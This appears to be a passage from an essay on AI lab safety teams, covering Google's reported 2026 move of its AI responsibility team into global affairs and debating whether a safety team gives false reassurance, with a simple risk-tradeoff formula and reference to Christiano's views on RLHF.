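In August 2026 several headlines said Google was moving its AI safety team out of DeepMind. They referred to the "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people, not to the alignment researchers who succeeded Leike, Krakovna and Everitt. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) says Google scheduled the move for early September, as part of a wider reorganisation. Google was also concentrating its AI leadership in California, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), and Demis Hassabis had moved from running DeepMind to a more strategic role as chairman.

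The responsibility team's new department, global affairs, also handles Google's lobbying. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes the team's duties as testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect their users. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. A few asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on its products.

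The two groups' subjects overlap, since the alignment team also runs evaluations for dangerous capabilities. But we can learn little from the move about the research from 2016 to 2022 or the people who did it.

### Does a safety team give false reassurance?

DeepMind's safety team may also have done some harm by existing. One LessWrong commenter thought the team was a good place to work, because its members could choose their research and had contributed little to DeepMind's products. The commenter mainly worried that a bigger team would lead more people to believe DeepMind's AI development was safe, which the commenter thought was far from true. But the commenter didn't expect this effect to be large.

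Another commenter was more worried about the effect inside DeepMind, where other researchers, their managers and their funders might push ahead faster because they believe somebody else is taking care of safety.

Guardrails can still be worth having. If a safety team reduces the risk from each new system by a fraction $a$, and the company responds by taking on a fraction $b$ more risk, the total risk changes by a factor of

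$$(1 - a)(1 + b)$$

If the team reduces the risk by 20% ($a$), extra risk-taking ($b$) has to exceed 25% before the team makes matters worse. If the reduction is only 2%, which may be closer to the truth for the early years, slightly more than 2% of extra risk-taking is enough. So the objection is strongest against a team that is well known but has little influence.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answers a similar complaint about human feedback. He thinks it is too optimistic to expect visible problems to force developers to look for deep solutions. His answer works fairly well here too. DeepMind was founded to build powerful AI, and Google bought it for that purpose. It's hard to believe that either would have slowed down much in 2018 because DeepMind lacked a safety team writing about gridworlds.

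Christiano also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, people who care about safety need to work at the companies that build those systems, even if their presence makes the companies look better.

Gato doesn't fully support either side. Its developers published without consulting the safety team, so they weren't waiting for its approval. They may still have worried less because DeepMind had a safety team, but no one has measured whether they did. The responsibility team's move is more troubling. If its members are right that they will see less of Gemini's development, they will have less chance of finding risks, though Google will still be able to point to 90 people working on them.
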